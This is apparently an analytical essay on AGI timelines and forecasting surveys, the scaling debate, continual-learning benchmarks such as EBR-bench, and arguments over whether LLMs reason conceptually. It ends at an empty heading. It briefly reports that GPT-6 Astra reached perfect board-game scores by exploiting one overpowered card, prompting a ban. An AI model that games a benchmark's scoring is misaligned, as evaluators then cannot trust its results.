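When the researchers held back some of the scores, the four-axis version predicted them much better than the one-axis version. This is good evidence that people and AI models don't fit together on a single scale. It is weaker evidence that AI models on their own need four axes, because most of the one-axis version's problems came from tests that people find easy and models find hard.

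The forecasts give three dates instead of the single date a pure timeline would give. If AGI meant overtaking top performers on all three of these axes, its date would be about mid-2028, the forecast for the slowest axis. But that is a middle estimate for one axis, and the chance that all three have crossed by then is lower than the chance that this one has. The axes also cover only what the benchmarks test, and there is no axis for long-term memory.

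Passing a human group on an axis can mean less than it seems. Every model since 2023 is above all the human groups on the scientific axis, because that axis's benchmarks reward wide recall. On one set of chemistry questions, experts averaged 43% and the best model got 81%, but this doesn't mean a model from 2023 was a better scientist than a chemist.

Four of the ten runs reached a second solution that explained the scores equally well. It used the same axes but placed the human groups much lower on the agentic axis and higher on the fluid one. In this version, AI will soon have passed every human group at agentic work but is still below the average person in fluid intelligence. The data don't strongly favour either solution, so the dates depend on which one a run happens to reach. Better measurements of people would help more than another year of AI scores.

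Results from later models partially test the fluid forecast, and they are mixed. GPT-6 Astra's high scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that AI may reach expert level on puzzles early. But the best models were still inconsistent on the elementary questions in *Humanity's First Exam*. Most of the errors involved vision, which some of the fluid benchmarks also need. Placing the new models on the axis properly would require running the index's own benchmarks on them.

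The forecasts also assume that progress will continue at its recent rate. METR estimates that Anthropic is now advancing at twice its historical pace, which is a reason to expect some of the crossings sooner.

### How wording moves the date

Small changes in wording can move a forecast by decades. In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. It asked some of them when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and others when machines could do the same for every occupation (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). It told both groups to ignore jobs where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to consider what would be feasible rather than what people would adopt.

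In the combined forecast, machines have an even chance of being better than people at every task by 2047 and of being able to do every occupation by 2116. These dates are 69 years apart, and the gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The dates should be close together, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and machines that are better at every task should be able to do every job, or nearly.

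Grace and colleagues don't know what causes it. One difference is that, before answering, the people asked about occupations had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job likely to be among the last that machines could take over. Perhaps this made them think about the slowest case, while the people asked about "every task" pictured a typical one. Picturing a typical task would be the same mistake as dating AGI by a typical ability instead of the last. This explanation would also fit another result from the survey. Researchers' estimates of how far their own area had come towards human level implied that a typical area would get there in 19 years, compared with 24 years for every task and 93 for every occupation.

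The format of the question affected the answers even when the definition stayed the same. Half of the researchers estimated the probability that machines would outperform people at every task by given years, and their answers reached 50% after 34 years. The other half estimated the year in which the probability would reach given levels, and their answers reached 50% after 17 years.

Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. To turn these answers into one date, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps depend on the analyst's judgement.

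The 2023 answers are now mainly of historical interest. AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions another wave in 2024, but in October 2025 its results were still "coming soon". More recent forecasts come from other groups, with other definitions:

| What AI must do | Who answered | Year of even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Every task better and more cheaply than workers | AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 |
| Every occupation better and more cheaply than workers | AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 |
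| Every cognitive task better than humans | Volunteer forecasters, 2025 | 2030 |
| Meet the forecasting site Metaculus's own criteria for AGI | Metaculus users, early 2026 | about 2033 |
| Beat strong professionals at most non-physical work, at limited cost | Experts, spring 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| The same | Superforecasters, spring 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |

The volunteers' figure comes from AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The Metaculus figure comes from Sarma and colleagues, who warn that forecasting sites tend to give earlier dates because they need checkable criteria, which are usually narrower than what people mean by AGI.

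Different definitions explain only some of the differences between the dates in the table. The volunteers and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts both considered non-physical work, and the volunteers' standard was in some ways stricter, yet their date is twenty years earlier. The volunteers chose to enter a contest about AI progress, so they probably already expected more of it. Sarma and colleagues also find that people who have similar training, work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. With a clear threshold, forecasters can see what they disagree about, but they may still disagree.

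### Keeping, replacing or dropping the date

One response is to keep the date as a rough summary, useful mostly for tracking changes. On Metaculus the median moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Between 2022 and 2023, the AI Impacts forecast for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the one for occupations moved 48 years earlier. Each group came to expect human-level AI sooner, whatever it meant by the term. This comparison works only if each group's definition stays the same. If forecasters gradually lower their standard for AGI as chatbots improve, their dates will move earlier even if their view of the technology hasn't changed.

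A rough date may also be enough for planning. Sarma and colleagues want governments to use AGI forecasts much as defence planners use scenarios, to prepare for plausible and serious outcomes without first agreeing on how probable they are. But planners still need to know what they are preparing for. In war games held in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

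Toner would replace the date with named milestones. She sees two main uses for a term like "AGI". People who only mean that AI still has a long way to improve can say so directly. People who are predicting that everything will change should name the milestone that will trigger the change, and explain why. Her suggestions include:

- AI that fully automates AI research, which could set off an intelligence explosion
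- AI as adaptable as people, which could cause huge and permanent job losses
- AI that can supply its own energy, chips and other needs, and so could do without humans
- AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration, which should change how we treat it

These four milestones could arrive in almost any order. A company might automate its research with a system that still depends on human engineers to run the power stations that supply it. A single AGI date for all four couldn't represent such a gap, and a government worried about jobs would need a different forecast from a government worried about losing control of AI.

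Milestones also let people check their forecasts early, whereas checking a bare forecast of "AGI by 2034" has to wait until 2034 and may not be possible even then. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026, the median expert predicted that the longest time horizon at 80% success would rise from 1.5 hours when the survey opened to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The preview of Mythos came close to that before the survey closed. Todd scored a wider set of predictions against 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had underestimated how fast AI would improve, especially superforecasters and the general public.

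Some of Toner's milestones have the same problem as AGI, to a lesser degree. "As adaptable as people" needs a standard for adaptability, and researchers have no agreed test for consciousness. The more precisely someone defines a milestone, the more likely a system is to meet the definition but lack the importance that led people to choose the milestone. Naming several milestones reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

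Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want AI researchers to stop treating AGI as their main goal. They argue that a vague aim encourages bad science, because nobody can say what result would count against it, and that calling a system "general" lets its makers put off deciding what it is for. They also object to presenting AGI as a purely technical matter, because any definition of intelligence reflects views about which abilities are worth having. They want researchers to pursue many specific goals, chosen by a wider range of people. If the field needs one shared aim, they propose supporting and benefiting human beings.

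This argument applies better to what we build than to what we predict. Companies can build very general systems whether or not academics approve of the goal, and the rest of us would still want to know when that might happen. "Benefiting human beings" is also at least as vague as "AGI". But their case for specific goals fits well with Toner's case for specific forecasts, and someone could accept both while still using "AGI" in conversation.

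People who expect AI to transform the world soon reply that AI might automate AI research before it has all the abilities on anyone's list. Suppose research needs only three of the five abilities in the earlier example. If the abilities are independent, the chance of having those three by 2030 is 0.8³, or 51%, compared with 33% for all five. The automated researchers could then work on the other two, so the most important date would be when AI has the three abilities research needs, rather than all five.

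In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. It warns that AI might then improve faster than people can understand or control, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace that progress. Before METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace, the most bullish of Lifland and colleagues gave this type of automation only an even chance of arriving before 2029. They now all expect it in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows progress much.

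The reply replaces AGI with a milestone from Toner's list, so it does not defend a pure timeline. It also depends on how quickly the missing abilities would follow. Automated researchers could run thousands of experiments on code in a day, but they might have to wait six months to find out whether a system learns from six months in a job. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer was about an even chance that the argument is broadly correct.

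## Scale or a missing capacity

AGI timelines depend partly on whether the last ability to be developed needs only more computing power or a new idea.

The scaling claim is that today's methods will produce general intelligence if given more computing power and data. Its critics make the missing-capacity claim, which is that some ability general intelligence needs will stay near its present level until developers change the method. People usually state both claims too loosely for any result to count against them.

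### Making the claims testable

The claim that enough scale will produce AGI is hard to refute unless it specifies how much computing power is enough. Thane Ruthenis explains why in a comment on *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Ruthenis imagines an infinitely large flowchart that gives a general intelligence's response to every possible sequence of observations. On a big enough computer, it would behave exactly like that intelligence, but this leaves open whether companies could afford enough scale. A claim that is easier to test would be that models will reach human level on every ability with at most a thousand times today's computing power. If one ability barely improved over the first hundredfold increase, that would count against it.

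Anyone who claims that AI systems lack a capacity needs to name it and say how to measure it. "Language models don't really understand" is compatible with any test result. A testable claim would be that an agent whose model stays fixed after training won't improve at an unfamiliar job with practice, since a single such agent that did improve would disprove it.

Both claims also depend on what counts as the same method. Developers now train models by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) as well as on text, connect them to tools and let them keep notes. In announcing *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI attributed the model to combined work on initial training, reinforcement learning and alignment. Supporters of scaling can treat reinforcement learning as one more process to scale, while critics can say it supplies what text prediction lacked.

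Tools also make it hard to settle whether scaling is enough. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of scaling, wants to combine neural networks with symbolic AI, which follows explicit rules as ordinary software does. In Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, he argues that AI companies have quietly adopted symbolic methods, for instance in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, while insisting in public that scaling is enough. A supporter of scaling could answer that human programmers use computers too. When a model keeps notes, supporters can point out that the model itself hasn't changed, while critics can reply that it needs the notes because it can't remember.

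A fair rule is that "the current method" means whatever was standard when the prediction was made. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers is then a new method for a prediction from 2022, but part of the current method for one from late 2025.

Mowshowitz insists that any projection of progress includes the discovery of new methods. He quotes the AI writer Ethan Mollick on computer chips, whose density grew exponentially for 60 years because engineers kept finding new techniques as old ones reached their limits. He also quotes the investor Paul Graham, who says AI insiders think they need several new discoveries and expect to make them at the same rate as in the past. But we can't predict from a steady rate of discovery when any particular discovery will come. An agent that can't learn needs a technique for learning in particular, while chip makers could use any technique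 that packed in more transistors.

### Who expects what

Supporters of scaling often cite "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that general methods that exploit growing computing power had repeatedly beaten methods with human knowledge built in, including in chess, Go and speech recognition. The scaling hypothesis is the stronger claim that one existing method needs only more resources. Sutton doesn't believe this about LLMs. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he estimates that they make up roughly a quarter of intelligence, and he has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning.

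The simple version of the hypothesis had powerful supporters until recently. Marcus recalls in Fortune (2025) that Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, was still championing it in May 2024, and that by the end of that year the company's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was echoing Marcus's doubts. Anthropic's leaders have defended something close to it since. In August 2025 the company's co-founder Jack Clark thought very powerful AI was on track to be buildable by the end of 2026. Khoja and Hiscott quote its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that same month that ideas very close to existing ones could perhaps provide continual learning, meaning learning that carries on after a model's release. Amodei did not expect more computing power alone to do this.

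Khoja and Hiscott sort the gaps between GPT-5 and AGI by whether closing them would take ordinary engineering, a "standard breakthrough" about as big as the first reasoning models, or a "paradigm shift" like the one that produced LLMs. In October 2025 they put almost everything under ordinary engineering. On part of a spatial reasoning test, for example, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% fifteen months later, compared with 88.9% for people. Another ten months at that pace would close the gap. They thought that only continual learning needed a breakthrough and that probably nothing needed a paradigm shift.

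Others think AI needs new principles. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said before leaving Meta in 2025 that "we are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs", according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. In the same article, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, says the age of scaling ran from 2020 to 2025 and the field has returned to an age of research, now with big computers. In *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead*, Marcus calls for symbolic methods, an understanding of cause and effect, and world models, which represent how the physical world works. Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills.

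These critics agree that something is missing but disagree about what it is. Their theories make different predictions, so a forecaster who wants to use their view has to choose among them.

In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in March 2025, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The Decoder reports that 475 people took part, 67% of them academics and 53% from North America. The survey accompanied a report by 24 AI researchers, who named long-term planning, continual learning and a structured memory of past events among the weaknesses of current systems.

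The Decoder's headline was about language models, but the question covered all current approaches, so the result expresses broader doubt than the headline suggests. A respondent could also reject scaling and still expect a new method within five years, so the result doesn't give a timeline. The meaning of "current approaches" has changed too. The panel worked between the summer of 2024 and the spring of 2025, when companies were only starting to release reasoning models, and the 76% figure doesn't show how many respondents would include those models' training in the phrase.

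### The first-step fallacy

Dreyfus used the term "first-step fallacy" for treating every success in AI as a step towards human-level intelligence. The comparison between a monkey climbing a tree and a landing on the moon, which Mitchell repeated in 2021, illustrates the fallacy. Ruthenis gives the example of Cyc, a project that tried to build AGI by paying experts to type in common-sense knowledge one statement at a time. Its founders expected Cyc to eventually know enough to read and learn unaided. The project took about $200 million and 2,000 person-years, and reached 30 million statements. The number of statements grew exponentially, doubling roughly every six years, but Cyc never began to learn on its own. Ruthenis sees the same pattern in AI companies that pay experts to write thousands of training problems.

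The obvious reply is that successful projects have first steps too. The Wright brothers' first powered flight, in 1903, lasted 12 seconds. A sceptic could have made the joke about the monkey to anyone who then predicted a flight across the Atlantic, but two pilots made that flight non-stop 16 years later.

Measuring the capacity that is supposedly missing helps to tell a real first step from a false one. A monkey that climbs a taller tree gets closer to the moon, but it is no nearer the speed of about 11 kilometres a second needed to escape the Earth's gravity. Someone who tracked speed instead of height would have seen no progress. Likewise, if critics say that AI can't learn from experience, we should track how much it learns from experience, regardless of its average score.

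### Predictions that an ability would stay out of reach

Some critics have made specific predictions that turned out to be wrong. In January 2022, LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains anything so obvious. Within about a year, chatbots could answer questions about such situations. LeCun had underestimated how much a model can learn about physical objects from text.

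LeCun's wider theory, that AI needs a better model of the physical world, remains plausible. Khoja and Hiscott describe a test from Meta in which models watch videos and judge whether the events in them are physically possible. In late 2025 the best models did only slightly better than chance. LeCun's example tested only whether a model could describe what happens to a phone on a moving table, which is a different ability from spotting an impossible event in a video.

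Marcus's warning in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall is harder to judge. In his Fortune article, he presents remarks from late 2024 as the first signs that he was right, including the investor Marc Andreessen's comment that models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities". AI has improved enormously since then, but much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning for reasoning, a new method by 2022 standards. Marcus can therefore argue that scaling up text prediction wasn't enough, while his opponents can argue that deep learning never hit a wall.

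Bouchard (2025) made a bolder claim in *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, published in November 2025. Bouchard wrote that LLMs had not produced a single correct and novel idea in any academic field, and doubted that they would even with a million times more data and computing power. Less than a year later, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Data and computing power had not grown a millionfold by then, and reinforcement learning was already standard practice when Bouchard wrote, so a change of method is a much weaker excuse for Bouchard than for Marcus.

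Optimists have also made wrong predictions. In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In September, Mowshowitz estimated that AI was writing about 40% of code, and 20% to 25% of the code that companies put into use. He blamed the error mainly on how slowly people adopt new technology. A commenter objected that Amodei may have meant only the code at Anthropic, in which case the prediction was too vague to score.

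A critic may predict that current systems won't acquire some ability because it requires an ingredient they lack. If they do acquire the ability, the critic was wrong about what it requires, what the systems lack, or both, but the failed prediction alone doesn't show which. Training may have supplied the ingredient without anyone planning it, or the ability may never have required it, as with chess.

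So critics can keep their theory and name a harder ability, but their theory should lose credibility. Suppose a critic's theory gives an ability a 5% chance of arriving within two years, and a rival theory gives it 50%. If the ability arrives, the odds in favour of the critic's theory fall by a factor of ten. If it doesn't, they rise by a factor of 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. The critic would need four correct predictions like this to make up for one failure.

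### Learning from experience

Learning is a good ability to test, since Bouchard, Sutton, and Khoja and Hiscott all say current systems do it badly. Bouchard's main example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. It first imitated a large collection of human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years to reach the top league. Bouchard generously assumes that a professional player has spent 16 hours a day on the game from birth to the age of 35. That adds up to about 23 years of continuous play, so AlphaStar needed more than 2,500 times as much play as a person.

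Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks, who argued in 2026 that AI already has general intelligence, reply that learning slowly doesn't lower the skill a system ends up with. Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that they consider many human qualities inessential to general intelligence. Their reply about slow learning is convincing for a fixed skill. A pianist who took 30 years to learn a sonata may play it as well as one who took three, and a company can copy a trained model to a million computers without repeating the training.

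The argument is less convincing when the task keeps changing. Bouchard thinks that being able to do a task includes adapting when it changes, and mentions a conjecture by some top players that AlphaStar's results stopped improving because opponents who met it repeatedly learned to beat it. AlphaStar wasn't learning about those opponents. If most jobs keep changing in this way, a system that stops learning at release will keep falling behind.

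AlphaStar is also an unrepresentative example. It had to learn everything from StarCraft, while a human beginner already knows what armies and maps are. LLMs, like people, start a new task already knowing a lot. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on the levels it completed. Training an LLM still takes far more text than anyone could read, but once trained, the best model can work out some unfamiliar environments at least as efficiently as people.

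That leaves the question of what a model keeps. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes the possibilities with one formula:

(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

- θ is the model's weights, the adjustable values that training sets.
- s is whatever the agent stores outside the model, such as notes or saved procedures.
- e is the new experience.
- U is the rule that turns experience into new weights θ′, new stored material s′, or both.

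Most agents in use today change only s. Changing θ is riskier, because new training can overwrite what a network already knows. Researchers described this problem, known as catastrophic forgetting, in 1989. Sutton calls it "totally curable". Until a cure is in general use, agents must learn on the job mainly by writing things down or keeping earlier work in their context (the text a model can take in at once).

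### Practising a board game

Epoch AI built its board-game benchmark, EBR-bench, to test this. In Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure card-based game, the player explores a wilderness and completes objectives. The benchmark uses the first part of the game, which takes an experienced person two to four hours and has 21 objectives. A model plays it repeatedly, and only the last games count. The model can take notes, which it needs because the full record of its games soon becomes too long for its context window. When that happens, software replaces the older text with a summary.

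Epoch AI published the first results in July, in *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026). Across 30 games, the scores of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed roughly flat, far below an expert human's 20 objectives. These models scored better than models from a year earlier, but only because they started at a higher level.

Before each game the player builds a deck of cards. The choice of deck can double the maximum score, so it makes sense to try many, but the models tried few. They also managed fatigue poorly. Fatigue is a penalty that removes cards from the deck, and the day ends when none are left. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round to fatigue and a random player loses 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1, which gave them about eight rounds a day compared with the expert's 15. Even a strategy guide written by an experienced player added only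 2 to 3.5 objectives, although a more detailed guide later helped more.

By October, three months later, Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* page instead reported a real benefit from practice. Epoch AI now runs each model twice, once with ten games and once with two, and compares the best of the last two games in each run. In one setting, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten games than with two. Other leading models gained two or three.

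GPT-6 Astra made the highest scores by exploiting one overpowered card. In an October update, Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen reported that this gave it a perfect score in more than half of its attempts. Epoch AI banned the card, although its best human player had used it too. Without the card, Astra still beat the median score of the 13 people who finished Epoch AI's human trial, and frontier models occasionally matched the best of them. However, a high score is evidence of learning only if the same model does worse without practice.

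These gains count against the claim that an agent can't learn from practice while its weights are fixed. Models took notes in both July and October, but the newer models took better ones. The evidence is still thin, because it comes from one game and usually five runs per model. When Epoch AI had models play the game 18 times instead of ten, the extra practice had little effect. An outside audit of the July version also concluded that the way it handled notes and summaries held the models back, so the test itself may have caused some of the early failure.

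### Learning within a task and between tasks

Other benchmarks test learning in settings closer to real work. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on sequences of related problems in six fields. In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure column names and earns more reward for making fewer searches. Halfway through, the tables get new names, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

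A strong model might do well here without learning anything, so Asawa and colleagues ran each system both with its earlier experience and from a fresh start every time:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If a system averages 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it, it has gained 15 of the 60 points it could still gain, or 25%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best result, 25.4%, with the whole history in its context. When the same model had to maintain a notepad instead, its gain was 18.2%. The most expensive memory system, which keeps a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6%. A common failure was to form a wrong belief early and stick to it despite feedback.

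The result fits "The Bitter Lesson", because giving the model more text worked better than carefully designed memory systems. But Khoja and Hiscott call using a long context in place of memory a "capability contortion", and doubt that it is practical over weeks or months.

*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's AI research group, follows agents through 134 long tasks in science, software, office work and other fields. Each agent works for at least 12 hours and can submit work for grading along the way. The average score follows a smooth curve:

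S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

Here t is the time spent, S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time needed to reach half the ceiling, and β is how abruptly the score improves. With a ceiling of 60, a t_mid of two hours and a β of 1, the score is 30 after two hours, 40 after four and about 51 after 12. A curve fitted to the first six and a half hours predicted the later scores to within about one point out of 100. Scores on single tasks were much less regular, with long plateaus and sudden jumps.

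S(t) is an agent's best score so far, so it can't fall, and even random guessing would raise it with enough tries. A rising curve therefore doesn't prove that the agent is learning. Stronger evidence of learning is that agents did better when they kept going than when they repeatedly started over.

ByteDance Seed also compared models released between September 2025 and May 2026 on 18 tasks where they started at about the same level. The amount they improved over two hours grew with each generation, roughly doubling every three months. If that pace held for all eight months, the newest models would have learned about six times as fast as the oldest. This supports the scaling claim, since learning within a task got faster without a new way of storing experience.

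It is harder to measure how much a system carries over from one task to the next. *Continual Learning Exam* has 120 sequences of professional assignments, each with five levels. Later levels build on knowledge from earlier ones, and an agent has to pass each level to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of all levels and finished 23.3% of the sequences, even with feedback and a second attempt after each failure.

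The benchmark's creators take this as a sign of how hard sustained learning is. But a system with a constant 75% chance of passing each level it reached would finish 24% (0.75⁵) of the five-level sequences and pass about 46% of all levels. The real totals are close to these, so they could occur even if experience made no difference. Experience may still have helped, because later levels may be harder and learning may have compensated. Testing this would require giving the later levels to a copy of the agent without the earlier experience, as Asawa and colleagues did with their problems.

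The same question matters for automated AI research. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) gives agents a sequence of machine-learning projects and measures whether earlier projects change where the agents start, what they try and how well they finish. An agent that carried nothing over between projects could still be useful, but it would start its thousandth project no better informed than its first unless someone gave it the earlier results.

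### Changing the weights

In November 2026, a team led by Jiajun Fan published a method by which an LLM edits its own weights. *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026) describes the main experiment. A model with 27 billion weights examined its failures on mathematics problems. In many of them, it had run out of space before finishing an answer. It found a pattern of internal activity that separated finished answers from unfinished ones, and edited its weights to weaken that pattern. Its accuracy on 490 new problems rose by 6.6 percentage points.

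In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Downes (2026) thinks people may come to see the paper as a major turning point, and notes that larger models were better at repairing themselves. The result undermines the idea that a model's weights must stay frozen after ordinary training, but the model in this experiment only corrected a bad habit. Learning a new job would be a much harder test of the method. An accountant who joins a firm has to absorb thousands of facts about it and remember them for years without forgetting how to do accounts.

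If self-editing does lead to agents that learn on the job, critics can say that AI needed a new method, as they had predicted, and supporters of scaling can say that the method works on an ordinary LLM and works better on a bigger one. For a forecaster, the date matters more than which side was right. If an agent halves its failure rate after a month of work in 2027, as the State of AI Report predicts, and needs only notes and a long context to do it, the need to learn on the job will no longer be a good reason to expect a long wait for AGI.

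## Pattern recognition and conceptual reasoning

Critics who say that LLMs only recognise patterns often mean that the models can't reason. To assess this claim, we need to know the limits of pattern recognition.

Pattern recognition means responding to new inputs by their statistical resemblance to past examples. Conceptual reasoning means forming an abstract idea or rule and applying it correctly to cases unlike the ones it was learned from. Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, equates intelligence with forming abstract concepts and reasoning with them, so on this view a machine that only recognizes patterns is not intelligent at all.

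### Pigeons, a look-up table and a student

In 1964 the psychologists Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The birds could then sort photographs they had never seen. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, cite this as good performance without abstraction. New photographs of people look like old ones, so the pigeons may have sorted them by resemblance alone. A harder test would include a stick figure, which depicts a person without looking much like a photographed one, and a coat on a hook, which only looks like a person. A pigeon that sorted both correctly would give us some reason to think it had a concept of a person.

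A giant look-up table does neither pattern recognition nor conceptual reasoning. It stores an answer for each input it lists and has no answer for any other input, however similar to a listed one.

Suppose a teacher shows a student that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, and later asks about a hexagon. The student draws lines from one corner, cuts the hexagon into four triangles and answers 720. This is conceptual reasoning, unless the class divided up pentagons the same way last week, in which case the student may be repeating a familiar method. The answer is the same in both cases, so we can't tell which it is without knowing what the student had practised. For an LLM, that means knowing what was in its training data, which outsiders rarely do.

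The word "unlike" in the definition is also a problem. Critics often say that LLMs can fill in between known examples (interpolate) but can't go beyond them (extrapolate). One commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) replies that with very complex inputs almost everything counts as extrapolation. Suppose a system has seen 100 examples, each described by many unrelated measurements. A new example has a 99/101 chance, about 98%, of falling between the lowest and highest past values on any one measurement. The chance that it falls within every range drops to 96% with two measurements and to about two in a billion with 1,000, so by this standard even the pigeons were extrapolating.

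A more useful test is to change one thing at a time. Someone who has grasped a rule should keep getting the right answer when irrelevant details change, and switch to a new answer when the rule changes but everything else looks the same.

### Models of the world

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016, journal version 2017), by the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and colleagues, draws a related contrast. The pattern recognition approach gives priority to prediction, such as predicting the right label for a picture, while the alternative gives priority to models of the world. These models represent what there is and what causes what, so they can be used to explain and plan as well as predict. Lake and colleagues think that people, like scientists, are mainly model builders.

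One of their examples is Frostbite, an old video game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. DeepMind trained a program to play it for points. A person who knows the game can immediately try to finish with the lowest possible score, or to beat a friend by only a little, because they know what the ice and the igloo do. The program had learned which moves tend to raise the score, so a new goal would have required extensive retraining.

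LLMs are trained to predict text, which seems to make them pattern recognizers, like the Frostbite program. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) argues this using the example of smoke. A model that reads "smoke" often produces "fire" because the two words frequently appear together as effect and cause, and the output looks like causal inference.

But training a system to predict doesn't determine how it predicts. A network that has seen 10,000 of the 810,000 sums of two three-digit numbers is unlikely to get the rest right unless it has found a procedure that works like addition. Mitchell's essay *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, quotes Sutskever as saying that a network trained to predict text accurately learns "a world model". Mitchell replies that the strange errors of LLMs show that any world models they have are unlike those of humans.

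Both could be right, since a model of the world can be useful without being humanlike. Lake and colleagues also give pattern recognition a supporting role, in which it makes common inferences quickly. Their contrast depends on whether a system can cope when the goal or the circumstances change, which we can test.

### The exchange in *Nature*

In February 2026 the journal *Nature* published the boldest recent argument that AI has already crossed the boundary, Chen, Belkin and colleagues' *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026). It runs roughly as follows:

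1. We credit other people with general intelligence because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.
2. We should judge machines by the same standard.
3. The standard is breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, with real depth in each. It doesn't require perfection, mastery of everything or a humanlike design.
4. The best LLMs have this breadth and depth.
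5. So the best LLMs have general intelligence.

They also set aside autonomy and fast learning as inessential. Johnson describes the evidence for the fourth premise as a series of tiers. The lowest tier is ordinary conversation. In a 2025 experiment, judges identified GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real humans. The next tier is expert work, such as earning gold-medal scores in the mathematical olympiad and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest tier is revolutionary scientific discovery, which Chen and colleagues did not require because few people achieve it either.

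Quattrociocchi and colleagues published a short reply in *Nature* and a longer version online. Their argument is:

1. AGI originally meant flexible competence that holds up in unfamiliar situations.
2. Very different processes can produce the same outputs.
3. So a correct output does not reveal whether the process behind it would work elsewhere.
4. Benchmarks test narrow skills under controlled conditions, and companies increasingly train for them.
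5. So high scores on benchmarks do not establish general intelligence.

They also describe a study in which people and LLMs rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was mixed or incomplete, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers even when told the evidence was uncertain. They also cite medical tests on which models stayed accurate after researchers removed key information. A model that can give the right diagnosis without the patient's scan may not be using the scan when it has it.

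This reply is a good objection to inferring too much from a score, but it can't establish that LLMs lack general intelligence. That requires examples of failure, and the paper offers several, including sensitivity to wording and dependence on people to set and check tasks. It also cites an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that automation by AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. The estimate is weak evidence about intelligence, because it is a forecast and because firms can take decades to reorganise around a new technology.

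The main disagreement is over the second premise of Chen and colleagues, that the same behaviour should count equally for people and machines. As with IQ puzzles, passing the bar exam may go along with wider abilities in people but not in machines. Mitchell points out that people who write exams for humans also assume that candidates haven't memorised large parts of the internet. Drawing different conclusions about a person and a machine from the same exam result therefore isn't prejudice. This is a reason to test the machine's other skills, but a much weaker reason to disregard a machine that has passed a wide range of tests.

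Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, rejects the premise for another reason. He argues that we have no alternative explanation for human thought, but that engineers built LLMs to optimise text prediction, and this known mechanism fully explains what they do. But "it predicts text" explains a correct proof about as well as "it follows machine instructions" explains why a chess program sacrificed its queen. Both statements are true, but they leave out what the system computed along the way. Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, says that nobody has a detailed account of how LLMs acquired their abilities.

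### The look-up-table argument

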